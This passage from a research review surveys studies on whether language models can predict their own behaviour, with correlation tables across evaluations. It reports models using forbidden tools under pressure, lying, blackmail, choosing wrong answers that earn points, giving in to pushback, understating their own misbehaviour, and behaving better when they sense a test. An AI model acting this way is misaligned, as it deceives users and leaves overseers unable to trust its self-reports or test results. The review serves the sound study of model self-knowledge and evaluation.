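Llama did better when it was shown the actual exam questions and the pushback and asked to predict each outcome. Averaged by subject, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at +0.20. But the average of the other models' measured rates, which can be calculated without asking Llama anything, correlated with its behaviour at +0.37.

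Even a perfect forecaster would score below 1, because the measured rates partly depend on chance. Suppose a model answers all 20 questions in a subject correctly and has a 20% chance of abandoning each answer. It will abandon four on average, but two or six would not be surprising. Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements to estimate the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could expect, which they call the noise ceiling. They excluded 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation because the ceiling was below about 0.71 or the model behaved identically in every situation.

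### Asking about AI agents in general

A generic-agent control asks a model what AI agents in general would do, to compare with what it says of itself. If the model knows something particular to itself, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better. These are the average correlations over all nine evaluations:

| Information given | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
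|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The model's own record in other situations | +0.19 | | |
| The exact questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Giving the model more information improved its forecasts, but asking it about itself did not. With the exact questions, the generic question did only about as well as the one about the model itself, and the difference was small enough to be chance. The model's own record was no more useful to the model than to an outsider. When Blandfort and Pawar gave the same record to Claude Sonnet 4, which they were not testing, its forecasts scored +0.28.

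The +0.35 correlation for other models' answers comes from averaging several models' forecasts, and an average is usually less noisy than a single forecast. It is therefore weaker evidence against models describing themselves in particular than it seems. A fairer test compares one model's answers with one model's behaviour. With the exact questions, a model's answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with another model's, a difference of only 0.02.

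In another comparison, each of the six smaller models forecast its own exam results and those of the other five, which were identified by name. Llama-3.3-70B's forecast of its own results scored +0.07, while the other five models' forecasts of Llama's results scored between +0.29 and +0.50.

The averages hide large differences between the evaluations. This table gives the results with the exact questions.

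| Behaviour | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves | Other models' measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating applicants differently by age, sex or race | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.29 | +0.31 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.28 | +0.46 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.62 | +0.83 |
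| Giving in to pushback | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.53 | +0.89 |
| Breaking an airline's booking rules | +0.11 | −0.09 | +0.24 | −0.09 |
| Passing an airline customer to a human | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.21 | +0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.17 | +0.73 |
| Blackmail and other extreme acts | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.32 | +0.30 |

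The last column matters because a model can have knowledge specific to itself only where it differs from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behaviour is its own with the formula 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation with other models' behaviour and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, about 56% of the reliable variation is specific to the model. The figure was about 4% for exam results, because models do worse in the same subjects, and about 97% for breaking the airline's rules. We can therefore learn little from a model's poor self-knowledge about exam results, because so little of the variation in those results was specific to it.

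Asking the model about itself had the clearest lead over the generic question in the two airline evaluations, where models differ a lot. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because other models' answers about themselves did as well or better, and each correlation rests on only seven situations. The models also saw only the opening of what could be a long exchange with a customer, so some of their errors may come from the difficulty of predicting the rest.

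### Could the generic question hide self-knowledge?

A model might answer a question about AI agents by imagining what it would do itself. Its answer would then draw on self-knowledge, so doing equally well on questions about itself and about agents in general would not show that it lacks self-knowledge. The original prompts made this more likely because they addressed the model as "you" when describing the situation, even when the final question was about other agents.

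Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote everything except the exam questions and other test material in the third person. In this version, tested on the six smaller models, answers about the model itself scored +0.37 and answers about AI agents in general scored +0.38. The difference between a model's two answers also did not predict how its behaviour differed from the other models' average.

Blandfort and Pawar found signs that models draw on their own processing when they read the exact questions. When a model was asked to predict how another model, named in the prompt, would do in the exam, its predictions matched its own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). This would make sense if the model partly worked through each question while predicting, much as Binder and colleagues had suspected. A generic-agent control cannot remove this information, because the model uses it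 whichever agent it is asked about.

The self-advantage can still reveal such information, because the answers would fit the model's own behaviour best. In the data used to choose settings, the self-advantage was concentrated in exam results and forbidden tools. In the final test, it shrank to +0.03 for exam results and fell to −0.11 for forbidden tools, so the earlier pattern may have been due to chance.

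After adjusting for how other models behaved, forecasts made with the exact questions still had a small correlation of +0.12 with the model's behaviour (95% interval +0.05 to +0.20). This correlation came mainly from the evaluations on pushback and on discrimination between applicants. Some of it may be self-knowledge, but a model could also achieve it by reading the questions well and noticing something that the other models' average doesn't reflect. Forecasts made from a description alone added no detectable information.

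### A flattering bias

Asking about "you" rather than AI agents in general made the answers more favourable to the model. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models gave figures 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the exact questions. On exam results, where a high rate is good, models gave themselves higher figures than other agents.

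Models predicted their own behaviour less accurately when the description made the misbehaviour more explicit. In one evaluation, an exam awarded the most points for an answer that the model believed was wrong. Given a vague description of this evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted on average that it would choose that answer 75% of the time. Its average prediction fell to 0% when the researchers spelled out what they were measuring.

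Some of these answers may be statements of policy rather than forecasts. A model asked what it would do tends to answer that it would not do such a thing and gives exactly 0, but it estimates a frequency when asked about AI agents. If the 0 is a statement of policy, the model has misunderstood the question rather than misjudged itself, but a user who takes the answer as a forecast will still be misled.

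Blandfort and Pawar also tried a survey technique designed for embarrassing questions. They asked models how many behaviours on a list they would engage in, without asking which ones, then compared the totals for lists with and without a sensitive behaviour. The resulting forecasts had an average correlation of 0.00 with the models' actual behaviour. The technique therefore did not uncover hidden self-knowledge, although the researchers say they cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

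They recommend the generic question as a less biased substitute, but it was no more accurate. Over all the evaluations, the typical miss was 25 points for questions about the model and 27 for generic ones. The generic errors mostly cancelled out in the average, as System C's did. On the exam with misleading points, models' forecasts about themselves from a description were 2 points too low on average, while their forecasts about AI agents were 31 points too high.

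### Did the frontier models know themselves better?

Blandfort and Pawar compared the frontier and smaller models on four evaluations: pushback, exam results, misleading points and discrimination. When the models were given only a description, the frontier models' forecasts about themselves scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models' (95% interval −0.12 to +0.17). When they were given the exact questions, the frontier models scored +0.36 and the smaller models +0.32.

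This does not prove that the two groups are equal. An improvement of 0.17 would be large for forecasts that averaged only +0.04 overall. Before scoring the final test, the researchers had planned to claim that any frontier advantage was below 0.05, but the interval was too wide to support that.

They also compared all twelve entries by exam score. More capable entries tended to be better at forecasting their own behaviour from a description (correlation +0.48). A trend this strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time, and the evidence is weaker still because each frontier model counts twice. There was almost no trend (+0.04) when the forecasts were based on the exact questions.

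Where the frontier models improved, their forecasts fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Letting GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro reason raised their scores for predicting themselves from the exact questions by 0.06 and 0.19, but raised their scores on the generic questions by 0.26 and 0.28. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that these models have a better theory of how AI assistants behave. They found no trend with capability like the one Lindsey reported for detecting injected thoughts.

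The comparison leaves out some cases where frontier models were right about themselves. GPT-5.5 never used the forbidden tool in the final test, and neither it nor Claude Sonnet 5 resorted to blackmail or similar acts in 480 runs at each reasoning setting. The researchers excluded these results, which they call floor effects, because a correlation needs variation in behaviour. But every model tested, large or small, had said it would never use the forbidden tool. This was true of GPT-5.5, while the forecasts of the models that did use it were 42 points too low on average.

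A blind spot can therefore disappear because a model starts to behave as models generally say they do. GPT-5.5's forecast was no better informed than the other models' forecasts, but it was correct in that test. The change in behaviour reduced error on an important question, and capability or safety training might produce more such reductions without improving the self-model.

Good behaviour in a test may not continue outside it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), draws on the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge found a link between a choice the model made and internal signs that it thought it was being tested, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how this changes the model's behaviour. If a model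 behaves better when it recognises a test, a forecast of no misbehaviour may hold in the test but fail in ordinary use, and an accurate forecast of its ordinary behaviour may be marked wrong.

The study's frontier models were also no longer the strongest by the end of the year. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced more capable models in November, which might do better.

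### Training that changes what it teaches

If models don't know their own tendencies, developers could try training them on a record of their behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models this way, following the approach of Binder and colleagues, but used rates of behaviour instead of single responses. They chose a tendency that varies a lot between models, so that general knowledge of AI assistants would not help much.

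The tendency is a bias towards saying yes. Suppose some questions ask whether the model would like more power, and others ask whether it would refuse it. If the model picks the power-seeking answer 60% of the time when that answer is "yes" and 40% when it is "no", the gap is 20 points. The researchers measured this gap in 151 categories of question and tested the trained models on 40 categories they left out of training.

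| Model | Correlation of predicted with actual gap, before training | After training | Change in the gap itself, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | 27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | 4 |

All four models became better at predicting the gap, but the last column shows a complication. Training a model's self-description also alters its behaviour, because the same parameters produce both. The model may therefore learn to describe accurately how it behaved before the training. Researchers who score that description against the old record will then overestimate the model's self-knowledge, so they have to measure its behaviour again after training.

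Repeating the training with the new record might lead to a fixed point, where the description stays true after the model is trained to give it. Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round. They say that Gemma nearly reached a fixed point, while Llama partly described its old behaviour. If the column labels in their published figures mean what they appear to, the claim about Llama seems to fit Qwen better. Qwen's forecasts matched its old behaviour (+0.95) more closely than its new behaviour (+0.85), whereas Llama's matched its new behaviour more closely (+0.93, against +0.74 for the old).

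The training did not produce broad self-knowledge. On the discrimination evaluation, Gemma's forecasts about itself improved by 0.41, but the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of Gemma, by 0.12, because the training had made Gemma more typical. The remaining gain of 0.29 seems specific to Gemma. The other three models had smaller model-specific gains, and none of the four improved consistently on exam results or pushback.

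Training models to predict single responses also did little to improve their forecasts of behaviour rates. After 30,000 examples like those Binder and colleagues used, Llama's accuracy at predicting features of its next response rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its forecasts of its behaviour across situations, made from descriptions, barely improved (+0.18 to +0.19). Qwen3-30B's accuracy on single responses more than doubled, to 70.2%, while its forecasts of rates rose only from +0.13 to +0.20.

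Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the gains were so narrow because a rate over hundreds of conversations may not be present in the model's activations at any one time. Information about the next response is already in the activations that will produce it, so training only has to connect that information to an answer. Without similar information about a rate, training could only teach the model to associate certain kinds of question with certain rates. They did not look inside any model, so this is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by checking whether an open model's activations contain its rates when it answers.

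The explanation has to allow for Betley and colleagues' models, which could describe a general tendency without any training in self-description. The two results may be compatible, because a model could accurately describe itself as risk-taking without being able to predict whether it takes more risks with money than with health. Blandfort and Pawar's correlations test only the second ability, since adding the same amount to every forecast leaves a correlation unchanged.

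### Intentions and personality traits

Questions about a specific intention can predict behaviour much better than questions about personality. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, June 2026) compared the two in eleven frontier models. The personality questions came from the Big Five, a standard set of broad traits, and asked, for instance, whether the model saw itself as cautious. The other questions followed the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts what people do from their attitudes and intentions towards a particular act. One asked whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in a card game that it then played.

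Each model did each task about 54 times, with different random settings and instructions. The correlation measures whether a model acts on an intention more in the runs where it states that intention more strongly. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation averaged +0.40 across three tasks, which tested risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty about confidence. A review of studies on people found a similar correlation for intentions, +0.47. The highest correlations for personality traits were only +0.06 to +0.07.

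This is far higher than the +0.04 that Blandfort and Pawar found, but the two figures measure different things. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model can identify the situations in which it misbehaves more, while Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether changing a model's settings and instructions shifts what it says and what it does together. Kocielnik and colleagues also had no generic-agent control, so an instruction that changed a model's idea of how any assistant should act could have produced the same correlation.

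Moving the questionnaire to a separate conversation tested whether the model needs to see its earlier answers. The last column below shows how closely a model's behaviour matched across the two setups.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
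| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between words and behaviour disappeared when the questionnaire was not in view. The models described their intentions in much the same way in both setups (+0.59), so mainly their behaviour had changed. With the questionnaire in view, models tended to adopt the policy it covered. Stating an intention helped to make it true, the opposite of what happens in a contrarian system. A developer who asks a model about sycophancy before release can't rely on this effect, because the model's other conversations won't include the questions.

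The implicit-bias task tested for stereotypes in how models sorted words. In both setups, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped responses. Someone who knew this could still use the models' answers to predict their behaviour, but anyone who took the answers at face value would predict the opposite.

Giving the models characters to play, each with its own description, made their self-reports more consistent between conversations. It did not restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it. A chatbot with a distinctive persona may therefore describe itself consistently in ways that poorly predict how it will act.

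When the researchers combined the tasks, only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku (+0.65) and Llama-3.3-70B (+0.66), kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Qwen 235B, which has more than three times as many parameters as Llama, fell from +0.72 to −0.14. The models come from different companies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it doesn't support the idea that larger models' stated intentions are more reliable. Llama did well here but had also forecast that it would never give in to pushback, so one kind of question is not enough to judge a self-model.
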